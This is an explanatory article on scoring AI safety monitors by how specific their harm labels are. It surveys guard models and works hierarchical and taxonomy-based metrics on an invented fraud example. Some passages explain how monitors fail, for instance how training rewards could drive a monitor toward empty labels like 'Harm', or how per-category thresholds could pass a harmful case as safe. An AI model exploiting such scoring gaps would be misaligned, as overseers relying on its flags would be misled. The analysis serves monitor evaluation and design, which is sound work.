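# Scoring Safety Monitors for Specific Descriptions of Novel Harms

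## Safety monitors, harm labels and why vague ones are safe to give

A safety monitor is a model that reads the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system, flags harm and labels it by type. Companies run monitors alongside chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) so that a flag can block a reply, stop an action or bring in a human reviewer. Most recent monitors are language models, which their developers usually call guard models or guardrails.

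A safety monitor detects harm by giving a verdict of safe or unsafe, and names the harm with a label such as "fraud" or "malware". Developers tend to report their detection results first, but a reviewer who has to act on a flag relies on the label, which can be accurate without being useful.

A model can be good at detecting harm but bad at naming the kind of harm. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several guard models on Aegis 2.0, a collection of prompts with 21 harm categories. Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, reached an F1 score of 73 out of 100 at detection but picked the right category only 25% of the time. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful cases that the model flags.) Some of the gap is an artefact, because the two figures are on different scales and Meta had trained Llama Guard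 4 on a different list of categories. It is probably not all an artefact, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, scored 82 at detection and 63% at naming. On an OpenAI test set with only eight categories, Llama Guard 4's naming accuracy rose to 70%, probably partly because the categories were fewer and broader.

*EMBGuard* (2026), which concerns a guard for home robots, reports similarly low rates of naming the specific hazard. The version with 2 billion parameters identified it 6.6% of the time and the version with 4 billion 23.4%, so even the larger model got the hazard wrong in about three cases out of four. *EMBGuard* takes the difference as a sign that hazard recognition is a distinct capability that comes with size, but two model sizes are weak evidence for that.

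Detection can work even when the model has learned no category for the harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed every training example on four risk topics, and the resulting guard classified prompts on three of them about as well as a guard trained on the full set. Similarly, a monitor may well flag a novel harm, one that no category in use covers, without having a ready name for it.

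### How guard models name a harm

The simplest labelling scheme is a fixed list of categories. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models that output a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe) and, separately, one of nine categories. Some of these are very broad, such as "Unethical Acts", which covers hate speech, harassment, threats, defamation and extremism. A call in which a fraudster uses an AI copy of a relative's voice to beg for emergency money would most likely fall under "Non-violent Illegal Acts", along with hacking and unauthorized drug production. Other lists are much more detailed. The one built into *SingGuard* (2026) has 8 dimensions, which are divided into 27 categories and then into more than 80 risk types.

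Other guards accept categories at run time. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 28 built-in categories, and an operator can add more by writing a name and a definition into the prompt. The model's first output token is a code for the category, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. A written explanation follows on request. In one example, an online shop had added a category for prohibited merchandise, and the model assigned it, with confidence 0.67, to a request for advertising copy about a mousetrap that also catches weasels. The model scored an F1 of 0.91 on a test of newly added shop rules and 0.75 when the instructions widened or narrowed an existing category.

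Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) don't use a built-in list in *AdaGuard*. Their guard receives a policy of 1 to 100 rules and a record of an agent's actions, and returns the identifiers of the rules the agent broke. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that also read the developer's policy at the time of use. This makes it quick to add a category for a new harm, but someone has to notice the harm first and write the rule.

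Free text removes that condition. Yu and colleagues trained their guard model, ProGuard, on category lists with randomly deleted entries. When the right category was missing, the model had to recognise this and write its own category name of about four words. Given a conversation about dogs and a rusted cage, and no categories, it wrote "Animal Cruelty". General-purpose models of the time were more likely to force a case into one of the remaining categories. With half of the Aegis 2.0 categories removed, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 32 at recognising cases that fitted none of the rest. ProGuard's larger version had an F1 of 64, although it had been trained on exactly this task.

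Free text also removes the limit on how vague a label can be. A monitor that picks from a fixed list can be no vaguer than the list's broadest entry, but one that writes its own labels can always write "harmful content".

### A tree of harms

To compare a vague label with a precise one, we need to be able to show that one contains the other. A taxonomy is the usual way to do this. It is a tree of categories in which each category is a kind of the one above it. The root is the top category and covers everything. A leaf is a category with nothing below it. A category's hypernyms are its ancestors in the tree, the broader categories that contain it. For example, "fraud" is a hypernym of "impersonation fraud".

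In this invented taxonomy of harms, every category above the leaves splits in two, giving 16 leaves four steps below the root. The diagram shows only the relevant branches in full. The true case is the cloned-voice call.

```
Harm
├── Financial harm
│   ├── Fraud
│   │   ├── Impersonation fraud
│   │   │   ├── Cloned-voice emergency call       0.40
│   │   │   └── Fake-executive payment request    0.30
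│   │   └── other fraud (2 leaves)                0.15
│   └── other financial harm (4 leaves)           0.10
└── everything else (8 leaves)                    0.05
```

The numbers are also invented, and represent the probabilities a monitor assigns after reading the case. The monitor is certain that there is harm and nearly certain that the harm is financial. It detects that the caller is impersonating someone to get money, but is unsure whether the caller is posing as a grandson or a chief executive, which are two leaves under the same parent.

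A label's specificity is the number of possibilities it rules out, whether or not the label is true. "Fraud" rules out 12 of the 16 leaves. "Fake-executive payment request" is false in this case, but it rules out 15, as many as "Cloned-voice emergency call". "Harm" rules out none, so once the monitor has flagged the case, that label only repeats the flag. It is an empty label, true of nearly every case and so uninformative about this one.

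### Two simple scores and what they pay for

Let $p(\ell)$ be the monitor's probability for leaf $\ell$. The probability that a category $c$ is a true label for the case is the sum over the leaves $L(c)$ that lie below it, or $c$ itself if it is a leaf:

$$P(c)=\sum_{\ell \in L(c)} p(\ell)$$

The table applies this to the example and adds the average credit that each label would earn under two simple scoring rules.

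| Label | Leaves covered | Probability true | Average credit if any true label earns 1 | Average credit if only the exact leaf earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Financial harm | 8 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Fraud | 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Impersonation fraud | 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Cloned-voice emergency call | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fake-executive payment request | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

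If any true label earns full credit, a label's average credit is its probability of being true. Moving from a category to its hypernym adds leaves and removes none, so this probability never falls, and it reaches 1 at the root. Even a monitor that is 99% sure of the cloned-voice call scores higher on average with "Harm", and better evidence can at most bring the two labels to a tie, at complete certainty.

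Exact matching has the opposite defect. It gives no credit for categories above the leaves, so the best policy is to name the most probable leaf, however improbable it is. In the example, that leaf is "Cloned-voice emergency call", which is wrong six times in ten according to the monitor's own probabilities. Even if the monitor gave each of the sixteen leaves an equal chance, it would still gain by picking one. The monitor assigns impersonation fraud a probability of 0.70, and that is probably the label an investigator would want, but neither rule makes it the best answer. Exact matching has an even more basic problem with novel harms, because the tree contains no correct leaf to match.

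Exact matching is common. In one of its internal tests, OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an answer as accurate only if it matched the reference labels on all of them. In an experiment with reinforcement learning (training in which a model's own outputs receive a numerical reward), Lin and colleagues gave 0.5 for the right safe-or-unsafe verdict and another 0.5 for the right category. Their categories include property infringement, which covers fraud, and economic crimes, which covers financial fraud. A monitor that confuses these two loses the same 0.5 as one that labels a scam as malicious code.

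Partial credit does not necessarily fix this. Feng and colleagues give a reward of 1 for an exact verdict and otherwise base the reward on the overlap between the predicted set of broken rules and the true one. By their formula, a guard that names one of two broken rules and nothing else gets about 0.33. But the rules form a flat list, so a guard that flags the right incident under a closely related rule has no overlap and gets −0.5, the same as if it had missed the violation completely.

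### What each failure costs

How OpenAI handles a dangerous conversation depends on the kind of harm. According to its post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI sends conversations in which users plan to hurt other people to a small team of trained reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat to the police. At the time of that post, the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI's later *Our commitment to community safety* makes an imminent and credible risk of harm to others the condition for notifying police. The company makes such referrals regularly, as reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

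A label like "harmful content" fits a threat and a suicide note equally well, so it doesn't show where to send either one. Someone has to open the conversation and identify the harm, and if flags arrive faster than people can read them, urgent cases wait in the same queue as everything else. A specific but wrong label causes a different problem. A threat against another person that is labeled as self-harm starts down the wrong route, and the next reader has less reason to check it because the harm seems to have been identified already. This argument is based on how the routing works, not on measurements of delayed or lost cases, and human reviewers can catch some of the errors.

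Some wrong labels are much worse than others. In the example tree, a cloned-voice call labeled "Fake-executive payment request" still reaches a fraud investigator, although the investigator will have the wrong victim in mind. If the call gets a label from the other half of the tree, it may never reach a fraud team.

Difficulty naming a harm can even cause a monitor to miss it. Lin and colleagues let operators set a separate confidence threshold for each category, and their decision rule treats a text as unsafe only if the predicted category clears its own threshold, which was 0.5 for prompts in their experiments. Suppose the 16 leaves of the example were the categories in such a system. The top leaf has 0.40, so the published rule would pass the case as safe even though the monitor assigns probability 1 to harm of some kind. This happens because the rule doesn't add up the confidence that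 the monitor has spread over neighbouring categories.

### The same score as a test and as a reward

A developer can use a score to compare finished monitors or as the reward when training one. In a comparison, a bad score produces a bad ranking but doesn't change the monitors. If any true label earns full credit, a program that prints "harmful content" for every flagged case ranks first. Anyone who reads a page of its output will see what happened, and the developer can report specificity as a second number next to accuracy. A reward normally has to combine accuracy and specificity into one number. Training then changes the monitor towards whatever earns more reward, usually without anyone reading its output.

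Feng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both use a training method in which the model produces a group of answers for each case, 8 in AdaGuard and 16 in ProGuard. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the spread, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If the reward were the any-true-label score, which neither team used, training would favour vague labels. Over many cases that look like the example, "Cloned-voice emergency call" is false 60% of the time, and training would make it less likely whenever it was false. "Harm" is never false, so it would never be penalised in this way. Eventually all the answers in a group may read "Harm". They would then earn identical rewards, so the differences from the average would all be zero and the reward would not move the model back towards specific labels.

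If the reward required an exact match, the same loop would favour confident guesses at a leaf, and writing "Impersonation fraud" would never increase the model's reward.

Yu and colleagues used one formula as both a training reward and a test score. It measures how close the model's invented category name is to a bank of synonyms for the true one. They deliberately set one of its thresholds low so that coarse guesses would get some reward early in training and the model could refine them later. This is sensible during training, because a model that never receives any reward has nothing to learn from, but in a test it gives a finished model credit for coarse names.

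Using the same formula for training and scoring also favours the model trained on it. On Aegis 2.0, the larger ProGuard averaged 20 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash 16, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, less than 1. Some of ProGuard's lead may come from having learned the style of name that scores well. This advantage can't be decisive, because the synonyms for Aegis 2.0 were new to ProGuard, and Gemini scored higher on OpenAI's moderation set, 36 to 29.

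## Hierarchical precision and recall

A label can be partly right. If a monitor labels the cloned-voice call "Fake-executive payment request", the label is false, but the broader categories it implies (impersonation fraud, fraud, financial harm and harm) all apply. The label "Fraud" implies nothing false but leaves out two categories that apply. Unlike the two simple scores, hierarchical precision and hierarchical recall measure this partial correctness, because they compare each label together with its ancestors.

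The measures come from biology. In *Functional Annotation of Genes Using Hierarchical Text Categorization*, Kiritchenko, Matwin and Famili trained a classifier to read articles about yeast genes and assign gene functions from a hierarchy called the Gene Ontology. Standard accuracy measures treated every wrong category as equally wrong, so the researchers designed a score that gives credit for partly correct answers. Later work often cites a 2006 conference paper by Kiritchenko, Matwin and colleagues, *Learning and Evaluation in the Presence of Class Hierarchies*, for this score. None of this research concerned harm labels. The scores for the invented tree of harms are calculated from the published definitions and are not experimental results.

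### Comparing labels with their ancestors

Let $c$ be the true category and $\hat c$ the monitor's label, and let $A(c)$ be the set that contains $c$ and all its ancestors. Hierarchical precision (hP) and hierarchical recall (hR) are

$$hP=\frac{|A(\hat c)\cap A(c)|}{|A(\hat c)|}\qquad hR=\frac{|A(\hat c)\cap A(c)|}{|A(c)|}$$

hP is the share of the label's categories that apply to the case. It drops below 1 only if the label brings in a category that doesn't apply, so it measures wrong content. hR is the share of the true categories that the label covers, so it measures missing content. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, use the pair in this way to assess how correct and how specific a model's description of an image is. "Conifer" is a correct but unspecific answer for a Norway spruce.

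Kiritchenko and colleagues give an example in which the true category and its ancestors form a set of four, the predicted category and its ancestor form a set of two, and the sets share one member. The hP is therefore 1/2 and the hR is 1/4.

The harmonic mean of the two is hF:

$$hF=\frac{2\,hP\,hR}{hP+hR}=\frac{2\,|A(\hat c)\cap A(c)|}{|A(\hat c)|+|A(c)|}$$

This is the ordinary F1 score applied to the expanded sets. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a perfect hP can't make up for a very low hR.

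In the example tree, the true path has five categories, from "Harm" down to "Cloned-voice emergency call". The scores below count the root.

| Label | Categories in label and ancestors | Shared with the true path | hP | hR | hF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice emergency call | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Impersonation fraud | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Fake-executive payment request | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
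| Fraud | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Financial harm | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| A leaf outside financial harm | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Every true label has an hP of 1, even "Harm", so scoring a monitor on hP alone would bring back the main defect of the any-true-label rule. Scoring on hR alone has the opposite defect, because moving from a category to one of its children never lowers hR. A monitor therefore isn't penalized for guessing a leaf.

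hF avoids both extremes. It puts the exact label first, its parent second and the empty label near the bottom. The middle of the table is harder to defend, because a false label, "Fake-executive payment request", scores higher than a true one, "Fraud".

### Should a false sibling beat a true but broader label?

"Fraud" and "Fake-executive payment request" each have two errors. "Fraud" leaves out two true categories, and "Fake-executive payment request" leaves out one and adds a false one. When the number of errors is equal, hF rises with the number of categories shared with the true path. "Fake-executive payment request" therefore gets the higher hF, because it shares four and "Fraud" shares only three.

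The result also holds for trees of other depths. If the true path has $n$ categories, a false sibling of the true leaf scores $(n-1)/n$ and the true leaf's grandparent scores $(n-2)/(n-1)$. The sibling's score is higher by $1/(n(n-1))$, which shrinks as the tree gets deeper but never reaches zero.

Kiritchenko and colleagues don't seem to have chosen this ranking deliberately. They required a correct step down from a category to raise the score and an incorrect one to lower it. hF meets this requirement by scoring "Fake-executive payment request" below its parent, "Impersonation fraud", but the requirement doesn't cover the comparison with "Fraud", one level further up. The argument for the measure was also mostly formal. Kiritchenko (2006), in *Hierarchical text categorization and its application to bioinformatics*, calls it superior according to "a number of formal criteria", and Stein,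 Jaques and Valiati (2018), in *An Analysis of Hierarchical Text Classification Using Word Embeddings*, point out that the claim was made without experimental results. So there is little reason to assume the ranking matches what the reader of a label needs.

There is a reasonable case for scoring the false sibling above the broader label when software uses the labels. Suppose a company routes flags by the third level below the root, which includes "Impersonation fraud". The false label "Fake-executive payment request" would send the cloned-voice call to the right team, while "Fraud" would leave someone to choose between two teams. Monthly counts at that level would also be correct with the false sibling but would omit the call with the broader label.

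The objection is that an investigator can't tell which part of the label is false and may look for the wrong victim. "Fraud" is less informative, but an investigator who sees it knows there is more to find out. A false sibling label is especially damaging when the harm is new, because it puts the first cases in an existing category, where nobody is looking for a new pattern. A broad label would at least leave them among the unexplained cases.

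For a monitor whose main purpose is to describe novel harms to people, the second argument seems stronger, and the default hF ranking is probably wrong. The gap is small (0.80 against 0.75), but in training even a small gap pushes the model toward the higher-scoring answer. How often a monitor should risk the narrower label also depends on its confidence, which a comparison of finished labels doesn't include.

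### Counting the root or leaving it out

The table counts the root, "Harm", as a category shared by every label. Kiritchenko and colleagues exclude the root because every case belongs to it, so it adds no information. *UkrMeme* (2026), which deals with persuasion techniques in Ukrainian memes, a task fairly close to harm labeling, also excludes it.

Without the root, the true path has four categories. "Impersonation fraud" drops from 0.89 to 0.86, the false sibling from 0.80 to 0.75, "Fraud" from 0.75 to 0.67 and "Financial harm" from 0.57 to 0.40. "Harm" drops from 0.33 to 0, which is appropriate for a label that only repeats the flag. But the leaf outside financial harm also drops to 0, so the score no longer distinguishes an uninformative label from a completely wrong one. The false sibling's lead over "Fraud" grows from 0.05 to 0.08.

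Leaving out the root also makes hP undefined for the label "Harm", because its set of categories is then empty and hP is zero divided by zero. The second form of the hF formula still gives 0, but a program that calculates hP first needs a special rule for this case. Amigó and Delgado (2022), in *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification*, count the root in their experiments to avoid undefined scores.

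The argument for leaving out the root applies to any category that all the test cases share. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (2026) drops kingdom and phylum, two of the top ranks of biological classification, because they are the same for all its samples. A bank that uses a monitor only for fraud could drop "Harm", "Financial harm" and "Fraud" for the same reason. In the bank's tests, "Fraud" would then score 0, "Impersonation fraud" 0.67 and the false sibling 0.50. Tests for a general chatbot could still count "Fraud", because there the label distinguishes some harms from others.

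The averaging method also affects the score. Kiritchenko and colleagues total the shared, predicted and true categories over all cases and then divide. *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (Plaud, Labeau and colleagues, 2024) calculates hF for each case and averages the results. For example, two monitors might each label two cloned-voice calls, scored without the root. Both label one call exactly, but monitor A labels the other "Harm" and monitor B gives it a leaf outside financial harm. Both have a per-case average of 0.50, while pooled totals give A 0.67 and B 0.50. Pooling restores the distinction between empty and wrong labels, but it also lets a monitor use "Harm" on difficult cases without lowering its overall hP. A monitor that labels both calls "Fraud" gets 0.67 by either method.

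### Changing the balance with beta

hF gives hP and hR equal weight. The general form in Kiritchenko and colleagues has a parameter, β, that changes the balance:

$$hF_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,hP\,hR}{\beta^2\,hP+hR}$$

A β above 1 favours recall and a β below 1 favours precision. Rewriting the formula in terms of counts makes the exchange rate visible. If the label shares $s$ categories with the true path, misses $m$ and adds $w$ false ones, then

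$$hF_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,s}{(1+\beta^2)\,s+\beta^2 m+w}$$

So a missing category counts β² times as much as a false one. At β = 0.5, one false category weighs as much as four missing ones, and at β = 2 the ratio is reversed. Kiritchenko and colleagues used β = 1 in their experiments. The table shows all three settings for the example tree, with the root counted.

| Label | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
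|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice emergency call | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Impersonation fraud | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Fake-executive payment request | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fraud | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Financial harm | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Harm | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| A leaf outside financial harm | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The false sibling scores 0.80 at every β because its hP and hR are equal. "Fraud" overtakes it once β falls below about 0.77, so a developer who disagrees with the default ranking can reverse it by lowering β. However, this also raises the scores of vague labels in general. "Harm" scores above 0.5 at β = 0.5, and it also beats the false sibling when β is below about 0.26.

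Leaving out the root removes the worst of this side effect. With β = 0.5 and no root, "Impersonation fraud" scores 0.94, "Fraud" 0.83, the false sibling 0.75, "Financial harm" 0.63 and "Harm" 0. For a monitor whose labels go to human investigators, this order looks more sensible than the default. But it comes from one small tree and assumes that false detail is four times as bad as missing detail. A developer would have to check that assumption against the problems that wrong and vague labels cause in practice.

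### Too specific and not specific enough

The true category in a test isn't always a leaf. An annotator may have chosen "Impersonation fraud" because the evidence didn't support a more specific category or because the taxonomy had no suitable leaf. Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, distinguish over-specialisation, where the predicted category is a descendant of the true one, from under-specialisation, where it is an ancestor.

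Their simplest examples use a path of three categories. Going one step too deep gives an hP of 0.67 and an hR of 1, and stopping one step too early swaps those values. hF is 0.80 in both cases. Similarly, in the tree of harms, hF is 0.89 if the truth is "Cloned-voice emergency call" and the label is "Impersonation fraud", or the other way round.

This symmetry is questionable for a monitor, because going too deep adds a detail that the reference doesn't support, while stopping early leaves out information. If the reference is "Impersonation fraud", both leaves below it score 0.89, whether the extra detail is a lucky guess, an invention or a correct observation that the annotator missed. A monitor that forces a new type of impersonation fraud into the nearest existing leaf therefore loses only 0.11. With β set to 0.5, stopping one step early scores 0.95 and going one step too deep scores 0.83.

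Kosmopoulos and colleagues also describe an earlier measure that is more tolerant of both errors. When a label stops early, the measure counts only the first missing category and ignores everything below it. They object that this tends to favour systems that stop early, and the example tree supports this. Calculating hF on sets trimmed in this way raises the score for "Fraud" from 0.75 to 0.86, above the false sibling, but it also doubles the score for "Harm" from 0.33 to 0.67.

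### Long chains of ancestors

Since hF counts every ancestor, a label gets credit for broad categories that are easy to get right. In the gene experiments, a standard classifier that ignored the hierarchy had an hF of 15 out of 100 at predicting biological processes, while a version also trained on the ancestors had 59. Kiritchenko and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to more accurate classification into high-level categories, "which are favored by the hierarchical evaluation measure". So a large gain in hF doesn't necessarily mean that the most specific labels have improved as much.

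The structure of the taxonomy can raise scores even when the labels stay the same. If an organisation places the tree of harms inside a larger incident database, with five more levels above "Harm", every label shares five more categories with the truth. Kosmopoulos and colleagues consider this dependence on the upper levels undesirable and propose a variant based on the lowest common ancestor, the most specific category that contains both the label and the truth. The variant calculates precision, recall and F1 using only this ancestor and the paths from it down to the label and the truth.

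For "Fake-executive payment request", the lowest common ancestor is "Impersonation fraud". The label's path and the true path each have two categories and share one, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. For "Fraud", the lowest common ancestor is "Fraud" itself. The label's path has one category and the true path has three, so precision is 1, recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.50.

| Label | hF | hF with five more levels on top | F1 from the lowest common ancestor |
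|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice emergency call | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Impersonation fraud | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Fake-executive payment request | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Fraud | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Financial harm | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Harm | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| A leaf outside financial harm | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With the extra levels, "Harm" scores 0.75 under hF, although it's no more informative than before. The lowest-common-ancestor scores are the same in both versions of the tree. They also give "Fraud" the same score as the false sibling, so a developer who sees merit in both sides of that argument may prefer them.

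For a single label and a single true category in a tree, the variant's F1 is $2/(d+2)$, where $d$ is the tree distance, the number of steps between them. Confusing two siblings therefore always scores 0.50, whether they are two types of impersonation fraud or the two halves of the whole tree. Kiritchenko and colleagues rejected distance measures for this reason, since they considered an error near the top much more harmful than one ten levels down. hF scores the error near the top lower, giving 0.80 for confusing the two types of fraud and 0.50 for confusing the two halves.

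The variant has a clearer advantage when a category has more than one parent. A taxonomy might list cloned-voice calls under both fraud and misuse of synthetic media. In a small example from Kosmopoulos and colleagues, giving the wrongly predicted category a second parent lowers hF from 0.67 to 0.57, because the second parent counts as another false category. The lowest-common-ancestor F1 stays at 0.50.

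Neither version handles lists of labels well. If a monitor names both the cloned-voice call and the fake-executive request, the combined set has six categories, five of them true, and hF is 0.91. "Impersonation fraud" scores lower, at 0.89, even though those two leaves are the only ones under it. The lowest-common-ancestor variant widens the gap, to 0.80 against 0.67. A penalty for extra labels can reverse the order. *GHiML* (Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2026), a paper on labelling seafloor images, scores only the most specific categories in a prediction and, at its chosen setting, halves the score for one extra label. Its formula would give the pair of leaves 0.50 and "Impersonation fraud" 0.88.

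All versions of hF also treat depth as specificity. Amigó and Delgado point out this flaw, as do Plaud and colleagues. In the example tree, deeper labels are always more specific, because every step down halves the number of leaves. Real taxonomies are less regular, and the one that Plaud and colleagues built from Wikipedia has leaves at depths from 2 to 6. If "Malware" were a leaf directly below "Harm", a monitor that labeled a malware case "Harm" would get an hF of 0.67 with the root counted. The same uninformative label gets 0.33 for the cloned-voice call only because that branch has more levels.

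## Distance and information content in a taxonomy

Other measures compare two categories by the number of steps between them or by the information they share, rather than by their sets of ancestors. Researchers developed most of these measures to estimate how similar two words are in meaning, often using WordNet, a large database that arranges English words in a taxonomy. The harm-label scores below again come from worked examples on invented trees.

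### Measures that count steps

The simplest measure is tree distance. Rada, Mili and colleagues (1989), in *Development and application of a metric on semantic nets*, proposed the shortest path between two concepts as a measure of how far apart they are. Let $\hat c$ be the label, $c$ the true category and $a$ their lowest common ancestor. In a tree, the distance is

$$D(\hat c,c)=\text{depth}(\hat c)+\text{depth}(c)-2\,\text{depth}(a)$$

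The true label "Fraud" and the false sibling label "Fake-executive payment request" are each two steps from the cloned-voice call, so both have an error of 2.

Another measure is the height of the lowest common ancestor $a$, which is the number of steps from $a$ down to the deepest leaf below it. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) lists it for classifiers that always name a leaf. It works less well for a monitor that can also name broader categories, because "Impersonation fraud" and its false child both get a height of 1.

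Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, needed a measure for machine translation. English "break" has no single Chinese equivalent, so their program looked for the nearest concept that Chinese has a verb for. They defined similarity as

$$WP=\frac{2N_3}{N_1+N_2+2N_3}$$

where $N_3$ is the number of categories from the lowest common ancestor up to the root, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers from each concept up to that ancestor. The ancestor should count only in $N_3$, since otherwise an exact match on a leaf of the example tree would score 0.83 instead of 1.

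With this way of counting, Wu-Palmer similarity is the same as hF for a single label on a tree. $N_3$ is the number of categories that the label shares with the true path. $N_1+N_3$ is the size of the label's set, including its ancestors, and $N_2+N_3$ is the size of the true set. Therefore

$$WP=\frac{2N_3}{(N_1+N_3)+(N_2+N_3)}=\frac{2\,|A(\hat c)\cap A(c)|}{|A(\hat c)|+|A(c)|}=hF$$

Wu-Palmer similarity is hF with the root counted. Plaud and colleagues count links instead of categories, which gives hF without the root. Either way, a developer who already reports hF learns nothing more from Wu-Palmer similarity.

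### Measures that count bits

Resnik, in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, objected that steps in a real taxonomy vary in width. In WordNet, one link leads from "rabbit ears" to "television antenna", and another leads from "phytoplankton" all the way to "living thing". He used the probability $p(c)$ of encountering an instance of a category to define its information content:

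$$IC(c)=-\log_2 p(c)$$

With base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the share of cases that the category covers. The root has 0 bits. If $p$ is the share of leaves, "Fraud" covers 4 of 16 and has 2 bits. Resnik's similarity is the information content of the most informative ancestor that the two categories share:

$$sim_{Resnik}(\hat c,c)=\max_{a\in A(\hat c)\cap A(c)} IC(a)$$

Lin, in *An Information-Theoretic Definition of Similarity*, derived a measure from assumptions about similarity, including that it should fall as differences grow and equal 1 for identical things. For a tree, the result is

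$$sim_{Lin}(\hat c,c)=\frac{2\,IC(a)}{IC(\hat c)+IC(c)}$$

The table applies these measures to the example tree, using shares of leaves as probabilities.

| Label | Tree distance | Height of common ancestor | Wu-Palmer, in categories | Resnik, in bits | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned-voice emergency call | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Impersonation fraud | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 3 | 0.86 |
| Fake-executive payment request | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.75 |
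| Fraud | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Financial harm | 3 | 3 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Harm | 4 | 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| A leaf outside financial harm | 8 | 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Resnik's measure gives the false sibling and its true parent the same 3 bits, because it counts only the information the label shares with the truth. Lin's measure also accounts for the label's own information, so the false sibling scores lower than the parent, but its 0.75 is still above the 0.67 for "Fraud".

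Jiang and Conrath, in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy*, turned information content into a distance. They set the length of a link to the information gained by moving from the parent to the child. In the simplest version of their measure, the distance is

$$D_{JC}(\hat c,c)=IC(\hat c)+IC(c)-2\,IC(a)$$

On the example tree, each step changes information content by exactly one bit, so this distance equals tree distance, and Lin's measure equals Wu-Palmer similarity with depth counted in links. The information-based measures differ from the link-counting ones only when a taxonomy divides unevenly.

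The main evidence for information content comes from comparisons with human ratings. Using 28 pairs of nouns, Resnik found a correlation of 0.79 for his measure and 0.66 for counting steps, compared with 0.90 for people who repeated the rating task. On the same pairs, Lin reported 0.83 for his measure and 0.80 for both Wu-Palmer's and Resnik's. These gaps are small for 28 pairs. Resnik also tried a rival measure based on path length, which did better than his on the original pairs and worse on a larger set. The raters judged how similar two words were, not whether one would be a useful label for the other, so their ratings can't show whether a false sibling should score higher than a true but broader label.

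### Separating missing detail from false detail

Like hF, all these measures are symmetric, although whether a label is true depends on the direction. Every cloned-voice call is a fraud, but most frauds aren't cloned-voice calls. Tree distance loses this distinction because it adds two kinds of step. The steps up from the true category to the common ancestor count missing detail, and the steps down from there to the label count false detail, so a label is true exactly when there are no steps down.

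An asymmetric tree-distance loss charges different amounts for the two directions. Mekala and Gupta (2018), in *Bayes-optimal Hierarchical Classification over Asymmetric Tree-Distance Loss*, an undergraduate project report, give each link one weight for going up and another for going down. If the weights are the same throughout the tree, the loss is

$$\ell(c,\hat c)=u\,m+v\,w$$

where $m$ and $w$ again count the missing and false categories, and $u$ and $v$ are their weights. With $u=1$ and $v=2$, "Fraud" costs 2 and the false sibling costs 3. Any $v$ above $u$ puts "Fraud" ahead. If $v$ is more than three times $u$, however, even the empty label "Harm" beats the false sibling, so a developer who wants to discourage false detail can easily go too far.

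Mekala and Gupta assume that, near the root, the penalty for a step down the tree is at least as large as the penalty for a step up, and that it becomes relatively larger further down. This makes the best label faster to compute, but they give no evidence that the severity of real errors follows the same pattern.

Plaud and colleagues describe another way to break the symmetry, from work by Cao, Feng and An, which adds a charge $k$ for each level of the label's depth. When the true category is a leaf at depth 4, the total becomes

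$$D(\hat c,c)+k\,\text{depth}(\hat c)=4k+(1-k)\,m+(1+k)\,w$$

The constant $4k$ applies to every label and doesn't affect their order. Setting $k=1/3$ therefore penalizes false detail twice as much as missing detail. The value of $k$ has to stay below 1, because at $k=1$ missing detail is not penalized and "Harm" ties with the exact label.

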